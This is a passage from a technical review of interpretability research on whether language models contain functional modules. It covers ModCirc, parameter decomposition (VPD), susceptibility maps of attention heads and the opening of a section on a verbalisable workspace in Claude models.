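ModCirc's modules recur more often than random pieces do, but they are hardly better on consistency or composability, the two criteria that concern what the modules do. Reuse without a consistent function is weak evidence for a shared vocabulary, because a component could appear in many circuits just by influencing almost everything. On one task, omitting the trained division step left reusability and composability unchanged and lowered consistency only from 0.33 to 0.31.

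ModCirc's results on GPT-2 Small look more impressive but are hard to judge. After finding modules with four ordinary language tasks, ModCirc recovered 23 of the 25 components in a circuit that earlier researchers had found for identifying who receives an object in a sentence, and seven of the eight in a circuit for forming acronyms. He and colleagues do not report how many other components the method selected, and a method that selects enough of the network will recover almost any known circuit.

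The descriptions are also too broad to be a strict test. ModCirc describes one module as "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", which He et al. match to heads that copy names and remove duplicates. They match nearly the same description to heads that copy letters into an acronym. A phrase that fits both kinds of head would fit many other functions.

The evaluation of the finished modules does not use ablation. The attribution scores are evidence that individual components matter, but not that a module works as a unit. The random pieces are a useful null model for how ModCirc divides circuits, but they come from the same trained network, so they cannot show whether a network without modules would give similar scores. Since the method takes the top ten components in every layer, however small their effects, it would probably find some shared parts in any network.

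### Random networks and shuffled groups

A recognisable label does not show that training produced a group. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated scores for how well a language model could explain the SAEs' features were close to those for trained transformers. This may be because random weights can preserve some of the text's structure, which an SAE could then detect. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only a small difference in such scores between trained and random versions of the language model Pythia-1B, but the trained version did clearly better on most measures based on known categories. So SAE features from trained models do contain more than those from random ones, but a readable description is poor evidence of the difference.

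Shilov and colleagues tested grouping by activity more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main method groups neurons by their influence on the prediction, estimated as activation multiplied by gradient. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing the group's neurons changed the prediction substantially but removing nearly all the other neurons instead did not.

For a null model, they swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the size of every group and the layers it covered. They also tried grouping neurons by activation alone.

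| How neurons were grouped | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| activation and gradient | 9.9% |
| gradient only | 6.3% |
| activation only, three versions | 2.5–2.7% |
| shuffled groups | 2.9% |

In Shilov and colleagues' study, groups of neurons based only on activity did no better than shuffled groups. This is the best evidence that neurons active together need not function as a unit. It does not refute Yu and colleagues' modules, which contain tens of thousands of neurons and cover whole texts, because Shilov and colleagues studied far smaller groups and looked only at the last token of each prompt. But it means that large modules based on activity need their own ablation tests.

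Shilov and colleagues also used groups of different sizes, combining the results from six values of the setting that controls group size in their clustering algorithm. The groups from the best single value explained 5.7 per cent of prompts, little more than half of what all six explained together, so different computations seem to need groups of different sizes.

Some groups were more redundant than others. In the six-neuron group for words that follow "an", removing any one neuron had almost no effect. Another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, depended heavily on a single neuron.

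When a language model classified 5,281 of the groups, 42 per cent completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 per cent mostly lowered the probability of particular words. Fewer than 4 per cent retrieved information or calculated. The groups therefore look little like modules for mathematics or writing. The search limited groups to 128 neurons, so it could not show whether they belong to broader modules.

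## Splitting a language model's weights into components

The methods described so far sort ready-made units, such as neurons, attention heads or SAE features, into groups. Parameter decomposition also looks for the units themselves. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits this into several vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to the original. Each component should capture one mechanism, such as attending to the previous word, wherever its weights lie in the network. A component can therefore include part of a neuron's weights or span several attention heads. Goodfire, the company behind the latest version, describes this as bottom-up interpretability in its *Paper Summary*. Any larger modules would be found by grouping the components afterwards.

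### Two ways to split one matrix

The simplest parts are rank-one matrices. The output of a rank-one matrix is always a multiple of one vector, U, and the multiple depends only on how well the input matches another vector, V. The matrix from the n-cut example, whose rows are the inputs and whose columns are the outputs, is the sum of two of these:

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = [[2, 2], [2, 2]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

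The first part responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the first part outputs 4 and 4, and the second outputs zeros. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the first part outputs zeros, and the second outputs 2 and −2. In each case, deleting the part that outputs zeros would not change the result.

Now suppose that only one input is ever active at a time. Both parts would then be necessary every time, and a different split is better:

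[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = [[3, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 3]]

The first part now holds all the weights from x1, and the second all the weights from x2. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the first part produces the full outputs of 3 and 1 and the second produces nothing. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone cannot determine which is right, which depends on the inputs the network receives.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four requirements for a good decomposition:

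- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible. (Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.)

A component that meets these requirements is a module under the ablation test, because removing it doesn't change the model's output on inputs that don't need it. It doesn't have to be a structural module, since it can include only part of a neuron or layer.

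The third requirement rules out a trivial solution in which each training text gets its own component, which gives the right output on that text and is declared unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important component would then reproduce the network's output perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. This solution fails when the components for other texts can also be partly switched on, because they spoil the output.

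### From attributions to an adversary

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, then trained the k highest-scoring components to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It also penalised components that used more ranks or layers than necessary.

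*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three faults in this method. Every component took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose k in advance, and the method found the correct mechanisms in toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later combine into full components. This saves a lot of memory: a matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,536 numbers. A separate network replaces the gradients and the choice of k. It predicts the causal importance, g, of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

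m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with a g of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards outputs that match the original network's and penalises high values of g, so g should stay high only where weakening the subcomponent would change the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that were too difficult for its predecessor.

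The third requirement covers every combination, but random masks mostly test typical ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, an optimiser could still find values of r that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such an optimiser in the training. The optimiser adjusts r to maximise the error in the output, while the rest of the training reduces that error.

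VPD also fixes a second problem, which is that some rank-one subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along V or against it. VPD penalises frequent use slightly more than proportionally, so a subcomponent that is important half the time receives a larger penalty than two that are each important a quarter of the time combined. Training therefore favours splitting the two jobs between separate subcomponents.

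### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside the word embeddings. They provided 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of the subcomponents used, or about 2 per cent, were important at any one token position.

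The researchers compared prediction errors to measure how much of the model these parts capture. The last column below shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same error.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| all, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
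| only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the important subcomponents gives an error fairly close to the original model's. However, the last small reductions in a language model's error take most of its training, and the decomposition loses many of them.

The decomposition does worse under adversarial search. The damage, measured as a KL divergence (zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical), was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, so the decomposition only partly meets the third requirement.

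The evidence is mixed on whether VPD finds parts that really exist in the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use barely changed. In transcoders, which imitate a layer using a large dictionary of features, the number in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary. But when they ran VPD from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 for the vectors U and V, where 1 means identical and untrained vectors score 0.13. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, which would make it harder to compare modules across models.

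### Attention spread across heads

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens and copies information from the tokens that match best. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time, but VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are each important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens. This effect is strongest in one head, but removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on attention to recent tokens.

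The same query subcomponent also pairs with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A behaviour can therefore involve several heads, which may also take part in other behaviours. However, a pair of subcomponents that detects phrases such as "it is" acts mostly in a single head.

### How the model chooses "her"

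After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importance values for it alone, with adversarial masks, and kept 150 subcomponents. They then drew an attribution graph, in which the strength of a link from one subcomponent to another is

sensitivity of the later one × activation of the earlier one × g of the earlier one

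The sensitivity is a gradient that counts only direct effects. Two pathways contribute most to "her".

The first begins at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer's feedforward block detect something like femaleness. One of them also responds to female names and to some unrelated scientific text. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", using query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token. There, an output subcomponent raises the probability of "her". When the researchers removed this output subcomponent from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his".

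The second pathway begins at "lost". Subcomponents that respond to verbs feed into the third layer's feedforward block, which makes a pronoun more likely. This pathway therefore supplies the type of word, and the first pathway supplies its gender.

The graph for "The prince lost his" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the graph for the princess. The prince graph has no femaleness pathway, and its most influential subcomponents for "his" are less specific to one gender. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

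### When a small subnetwork is enough

The researchers also searched for a graph without using random or adversarial masks. They looked for the fewest subcomponents that could predict "her" with all the others switched off, and found six. The table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the subcomponents outside each graph.

| Graph | Others off | Others at random strengths | Others set by an adversary |
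|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they give it a much higher probability than the full model does, partly because the search has dropped pathways that favour other words. By the usual standard, they still look like a complete explanation.

Suppose, for example, that pathway A raises the score for "her" by 2, pathway B raises it by 3 and pathway C lowers it by 3. The full network and pathway A alone both give a score of 2, so a search for the smallest subnetwork that gives the same score would keep A and discard B and C. B and C cancel out on this input, but each affects the prediction. Removing only C would raise the score to 5, and removing only B would lower it to −1.

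Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem probably affects any method that selects a subnetwork by masking without an adversary, including the methods used in much of the research on circuits. The same reasoning would apply to learned weight masks, such as those of Csordás and colleagues.

Minimal subnetworks can evidently make two tasks look far more separate than they are. The six-part graphs for "her" and "his" have no subcomponents in common, which suggests that the two predictions use separate modules, but the larger graphs share more than half of their subcomponents.

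This problem affects other kinds of evidence less. A double dissociation, for example, can hold even if neither group fully accounts for its task. The finding that a subnetwork is sufficient for a task also still stands, but it doesn't imply that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

The adversarial test may also be too harsh. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise normally cancels, but an adversary could remove the 50 negative circuits and shift the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, and they don't know how much robustness is enough. Their 150-part graph loses some accuracy after only four steps of adversarial search.

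They also demonstrated the problem on only a few prompts, using masks fitted to one prompt at a time. A mask fitted to thousands of examples probably relies less on chance cancellations. Their result is a good reason to repeat earlier mask studies with an adversary, but it doesn't show that any particular study was wrong.

### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

A rank-one subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so it is much smaller than most proposed modules. Even the simplified femaleness pathway uses four subcomponents in four matrices. In the toy models used to test the stochastic method, researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. Bushnaq and colleagues needed an explicit rule for the language model, and chose the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses:

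cost = Σ_i s_i · (log₂ k + α · r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of token positions where group i is important, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the information needed to name a group each time the model uses it, and the second is the information needed to describe its contents. Merging two subcomponents that usually occur together avoids naming a second group, but merging two that rarely do means describing both when only one is necessary. α controls the balance between the two terms. With 10,000 groups and an α of 10, for example, two equally common subcomponents should merge if each is important in at least 60 per cent of the positions where the other is.

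The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs until merging no longer shortens the description. One group contains subcomponents from the attention layers of two blocks that all respond to opening angle brackets. But Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups, because they found the subcomponents easy enough to interpret individually. They did not tune α carefully. The rule is also based only on which subcomponents are important at the same token position. Part of the femaleness pathway operates at "princess" and part at "lost", so the rule could easily fail to group its subcomponents.

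In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures for deciding which subcomponents belong together. Coactivation, which groups subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, achieved an almost perfect adjusted Rand index of 0.99 on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. Mayner had expected Fisher cosine, which groups subcomponents that affect the output in similar ways, to do best, but it scored −0.01, no better than chance. The best measure outside the coactivation family was K-FAC, which also takes the weights into account and scored 0.25.

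Coactivation has an advantage in the toy networks because each mechanism serves one input feature, so its parts are needed on the same inputs. Mayner's test on the 67-million-parameter model is more informative. With 1,024 groups, coactivation again preserved the model's predictions better than the alternatives. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", switching on only the groups selected by coactivation restored almost all of the model's preference for "her". The groups selected by K-FAC restored almost none of it, though removing them did less damage on unrelated text.

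Coactivation here means that subcomponents are necessary at the same time, which is a stronger condition than being active at the same time. The result therefore need not conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that groups of neurons based on activity alone did no better than shuffled groups. In Mayner's comparison, the shuffled groups produced no usable score on the language model, so the comparison identifies the best of the measures tried but doesn't show how strongly modular the resulting groups are.

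### Larger models

Fully decomposing a model's weights takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by decomposing only what a model needs for a chosen set of texts and leaving the rest as one large remainder. This brings the method closer to top-down analysis, since researchers first choose the behaviour they want to explain.

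They tried it on the 67-million-parameter model using CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. It took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these predicted CSS much as the original did but failed on other languages. The set is not a functional module, because the model also uses many of its subcomponents for other kinds of text. Removing a few more specialised ones, including one for indentation in CSS but not in Python, made predictions of CSS worse and left those of other languages almost unchanged.

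They studied how a model with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped the output vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and most other predictions barely changed. This is strong evidence that they had found the relevant weights, because the training never optimised for such a swap.

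Choosing a narrow set of texts has drawbacks. In the smaller model, the two Python prompts involved 77 subcomponents in the targeted decomposition but 1,708 in the full one, partly because the method merges parts that never act separately on the chosen texts. The CSS decomposition also seems to have missed some redundant mechanisms. Such mechanisms could preserve an ability that developers wanted to remove completely.

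The evidence from models with billions of parameters is less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure how interpretable the components were, they showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

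| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In the two larger models, removing VPD components was also no better than removing random ones at changing a chosen feature without disturbing others. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to VPD's reliance on the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix being split. Their own method links each component to a feature in the activations and trains the components to reproduce that matrix's output.

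This comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. Unlike VPD, the rival method does not require the components to add up to the original weights, or the unused ones to be removable in any combination. These requirements are part of what makes VPD's components candidates for modules.

Neither they nor Vigouroux and Sharkey grouped the components of these larger models into modules, and decomposing a single matrix could not reveal a module that spans several layers. It is therefore unknown whether decomposing the weights of a large model would produce groups as broad as the language and reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found.

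## Mapping components by their response to changes in the data

Unlike parameter decomposition, which looks for new units in a network's weights, susceptibility analysis uses familiar units, usually attention heads. It compares how they would respond if the data changed slightly, for example by including a little more computer code. Heads that respond alike to many such changes may belong to the same module. Grouping units by activation compares only what makes them active, but a susceptibility also depends on how a head's weights affect the network's predictions.

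### A derivative with respect to the data

The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetisation changes with an external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, put the data in the place of the field. If q is the original data distribution and q′ is another, such as code from GitHub, they consider the mixture

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

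where h is the share of new data. The susceptibility of a component C is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩_h / dh, at h = 0

Here φ_C is the increase in the network's average loss (its prediction error) when C's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The angle brackets mean an average of φ_C over many possible weights, in which weights with a low loss on the mixture count most. The constant nβ sets how much more they count. So χ is the initial rate at which this average changes as new data enter the mixture.

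A standard result from statistical physics makes it possible to calculate this without changing the data:

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance is positive if φ_C and ΔL tend to rise and fall together. Adding some of q′ reduces the influence of weights that have a high loss on q′. If those weights also have a high φ_C, the average φ_C falls, so χ is negative.

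The new data can be a single token in one context. Suppose that two settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 1 and 3 units, and that the loss on a certain token exceeds the average loss by 0 and 2. The covariance is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2)/2 − 2 × 1 = 1, so χ is −1. Changes that damage the head's overall performance also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it, an effect Baker and colleagues call expression. A positive χ suggests suppression, meaning that the head makes the token less likely. They subtract each head's average before applying these interpretations, so the values are relative to that average.

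### Sampling near the trained weights

No one can average over every possible setting of a network's weights. Baker and colleagues instead start at the trained weights, w*, and wander nearby using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights towards lower loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The resulting draws approximate a distribution proportional to

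exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

where L(w) is the loss and γ sets how strongly the draws stay near w*. For single tokens, they took 100 draws from each of four separate runs of the sampler.

Each head needs its own sampling run, because only that head's weights should change during the run. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, two mid-sized language models, have 384 heads each. Sampling all of them at a single training checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The sampler settings also affect the estimates, in ways that Baker and colleagues say are poorly understood.

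### Similar rows and similar columns

The results form a table with a row for each piece of text and a column for each head. Here is an invented example.

| Text to predict | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated surname | −4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| repeated variable name | −3 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| closing bracket | 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| closing quotation mark | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |

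Columns A and B are similar, as are C and D, so the heads form two groups. The first two rows are also similar, which means the network responds to the two kinds of repetition in much the same way. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds both kinds of similarity together. Each principal component is a pattern of variation with a score for every text and a loading for every head. In this table, the main component would separate repetition from closing marks, and heads A and B from heads C and D.

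### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, but no feedforward blocks. Earlier researchers had found its induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text, a previous-token head records at "Potter" that "Harry" came before it, which lets an induction head find "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In this model the circuit also includes a head that attends to the current token.

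They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including legal opinions, patents and code, and ran a separate PCA for each layer.

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Main contrast in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| second | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against repeated sequences |
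| third | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets against other tokens |

The first component has similar loadings on all the heads, so it doesn't divide them into groups. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model splits text into words. Part of it could also come from the estimator, which multiplies each head's average φ_C by an average of ΔL over draws in which all the network's weights vary. The average of ΔL is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern across tokens to every column.

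The second component recovers the induction circuit. All five heads in the circuit have positive loadings, and the other 11 have negative ones. The eight heads in each layer can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a random division would match the circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. A chance match would be this unlikely even though the researchers knew which heads to look for.

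They then repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different random starting points. The circuit's heads again had positive loadings, although the circuit had formed in different places. In the table below, 0:4 means head 4 in the first layer.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
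| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This is good evidence that a group with the same role recurs across runs, even though its size and the heads in it change.

The third component is harder to interpret. According to earlier ablations, three of the five heads with positive loadings help to match brackets. A fourth seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases and other patterns that loosely resemble brackets.

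Susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the effects of ablation in a check on two heads and two datasets. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the method provides new information. It also means similar susceptibilities are not enough to show that a group of heads is a functional module, because removing each head might have quite different effects. The evidence that the induction heads work together comes mainly from earlier studies of this model.

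### Watching the map develop

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small model through training. They computed a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 260,000 tokens in context. They then plotted the vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The points, coloured by kind of token, form a long, thin shape that they call the "rainbow serpent". It is long because the first principal component accounts for most of the variation.

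| Training step | What the model has been learning | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | common pairs of tokens | kinds of token mostly mixed together |
| 9,000 | longer patterns; previous-token heads start to form | word starts and word endings moving to opposite ends; a separate cluster of spaces |
| 17,500 | induction heads form | repeated sequences separating from other tokens |
| 49,900 | not determined | the cluster of spaces attached to the main body as a "fin" |

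The serpent became visibly thicker between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the second principal component's share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Other measurements had already shown that the induction circuit forms at this stage, so the thickening is a useful check on the map.

This time Wang and colleagues analysed both layers together, and the circuit was less distinct. The second component mainly separated the first layer from the second, although the circuit's heads still had the highest loadings within their own layers. The clear division in the earlier study therefore depended partly on analysing the layers separately.

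The fin, a new discovery, contains spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. The number of preceding spaces increases towards its outer edge, so the model may have some way of counting spaces. Wang and colleagues could not explain how the counting would work, but suggest that it may be spread across many heads. The fin may also depend on this model's tokenizer, which produces unusually many separate spaces.

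All four training runs produced the same overall layout, with the same kinds of token in similar places and a fin of spaces. In the first two runs, the fin began with its tokens breaking away from the main body, but in the other two it did not. The researchers did not examine the later runs closely enough to explain the difference.

### What a projection can add or hide

A flat picture cannot preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. For example, four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, but not on a page. Drawing them as a square makes the diagonal pairs look about 41 per cent further apart than the neighbouring ones.

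UMAP preserves local neighbourhoods better than large distances, so the length of the serpent and the gaps between its parts may mean little. It also tends to spread points evenly, even if some regions of the original data are much denser than others. Setting UMAP to consider too few neighbours for each point can produce false clusters. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear throughout.

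PCA is less likely to produce false clusters, but it can hide real ones. In a plot of the first three principal components, the fin overlaps a dense mass of other tokens, because the variation that distinguishes it lies in later components. So a map that shows no separate group is weak evidence that none exists. It is safer to identify groups from the original vectors and use the map only to display them.

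### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, took this approach with Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, including web pages, scientific papers and emails, and obtained 780,000 susceptibility vectors with one entry for each of 32 components. After removing the average response across components, they linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance. Conductance is the fraction that the n-cut sums over clusters, calculated for a single group.

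The search starts from a random point, ranks nearby points by how often a random walk from the starting point would visit them, and finds the cut-off in this ranking that gives the lowest conductance. It then sets aside the points above the cut-off and starts again elsewhere. Unlike many clustering methods, it does not need the number of clusters in advance.

It found 510 clusters. Some are grammatical, such as prepositions, words that begin sentences, and the verbs "will", "must" and "should". Others are specific to code, web pages or mathematics. A token's cluster depends on its context as well as its identity. An opening bracket falls into one cluster when it follows a function name, as in f(x), and into others when it introduces a multiple-choice option, as in (a). Conversely, different letters fall into the same cluster when they are variables that follow a multiplication sign.

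Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a closer check of 30 random clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their examples. The researchers also looked for SAE features that were unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the examples sampled from a cluster, and found one for 259 of the 510 clusters. Most of these features were fairly specific, as they were active on less than 5 per cent of examples from other clusters. But the SAEs came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and a match would be easier to find for the clusters that contain only one token.

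As a better test of the method, Gordon and colleagues checked whether the loss matters by repeating the analysis with random weight changes that did not depend on it.

| How the weights varied | Clusters | Average size | Variety of tokens (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, favouring low loss | 510 | 976 | 1.23 |
| random noise | 288 | 567 | 0.94 |

Random noise produced fewer, less varied clusters and did not separate opening quotation marks from closing ones. The loss therefore contributes to the clustering, but much of the clustering appears without it. Both versions used the same trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how many clusters an untrained network would have.

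The researchers then applied the method to five larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found between 241 and 358 clusters in each, fewer than in the smallest model. Sampling and measuring distances are harder in larger models, and a greater variety of responses may blur the clusters, so the decline does not mean that larger models have less structure.

Gordon and colleagues also recalculated the conductance of the original 510 clusters using each larger model's responses. Conductance remained clearly below 1, which is roughly the value for random groups. This test is lenient because texts that end in the same token would probably stay close together in most models.

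### Clusters of text are not groups of components

The 510 clusters are groups of rows in the response table, whereas a module would be a group of columns. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares tokens in context to cells and a network's heads to genes, so a cluster of text is like a cell type. Biologists find gene modules by looking for genes whose activity rises and falls together across many cells. The equivalent in a network is a set of heads that respond together across many texts.

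Rows can form clear clusters even if columns do not. Suppose one kind of text makes heads A and B respond in one direction and C and D in the other. A second kind pairs A with C and B with D, and a third pairs A with D and B with C. Texts of each kind would form a tight cluster. But any two heads would respond in the same direction on one kind of text and in opposite directions on the other two, so there would be no reason to group one pair rather than another.

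Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by arguing that tokens have similar susceptibility vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned the pattern behind them. Under this explanation, the response to that pattern could still involve every head in the network. To link a cluster of text to a module, researchers would have to show that only a few components respond distinctively to it, then test those components by ablation. The induction result comes closer to identifying a module because it divides the heads themselves, and independent evidence supports the division.

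### Later tests and larger models

Researchers can also reverse the method and change the training data to alter a network's structure. *Patterning* (2026) reports that using the second principal component to choose which training examples to give more weight made a small language model's induction circuit form earlier or later. Other changes to the data stunted the fin of spaces and produced a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. These experiments are causal evidence that structures on the map depend on particular patterns in the data, although they do not identify the heads responsible for the fin.

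*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) raises doubts about the sampling. It examines a related measure, the learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of directions in which moving a component's weights increases the loss. A component's susceptibility is approximately the rate at which its learning coefficient changes with the data.

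In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard SGLD moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the draws close enough to preserve the predictions, the draws showed little beyond the random spread SGLD would produce without the loss. They did not test susceptibilities directly, but if the same is true of susceptibility estimates, some may describe damaged versions of a network more than the network itself.

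They also compared learning coefficients with ablation, using a different sampler that stayed near the trained weights. The two measures ranked the model's 144 components similarly on artificial strings of brackets, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. During training, changes in a closely related measure of how tightly the data constrain each component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation effects with the median for the whole model, so much of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share, which is little help in dividing them into groups.

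Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) extended susceptibilities beyond language in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, using them to track when networks trained on data from physical systems acquire abilities such as detecting collisions.

The largest model with its own susceptibility estimates in this line of work is a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to score chatbot answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) wanted to reduce this model's preference for long or heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each training example affected the model's performance on a benchmark, reweighted the examples and trained it again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell by 14.0 points where the better answer did. The same weights also reduced the bias in a 27-billion-parameter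 model, without new susceptibility estimates. These susceptibilities describe the model's overall performance on sets of questions, not the responses of individual heads. Pythia-1.4B is still the largest model whose components have been mapped by their susceptibilities.

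## A shared workspace in the middle layers of Claude

Most of the methods described so far sort a network's parts into groups. The parts might also share a common format for passing results to one another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence of such a format in several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

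Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. The workspace has a small capacity, so most processing happens outside it. The researchers searched for representations that Claude could put into words, then tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace. The theory is also an account of consciousness, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their claims about its structure do not depend on the answer.

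### From a small change to a ranked list of words

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual stream vector by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Suppose the vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ and token position t changes by a small amount, δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If δ is small enough, the effect is nearly linear:

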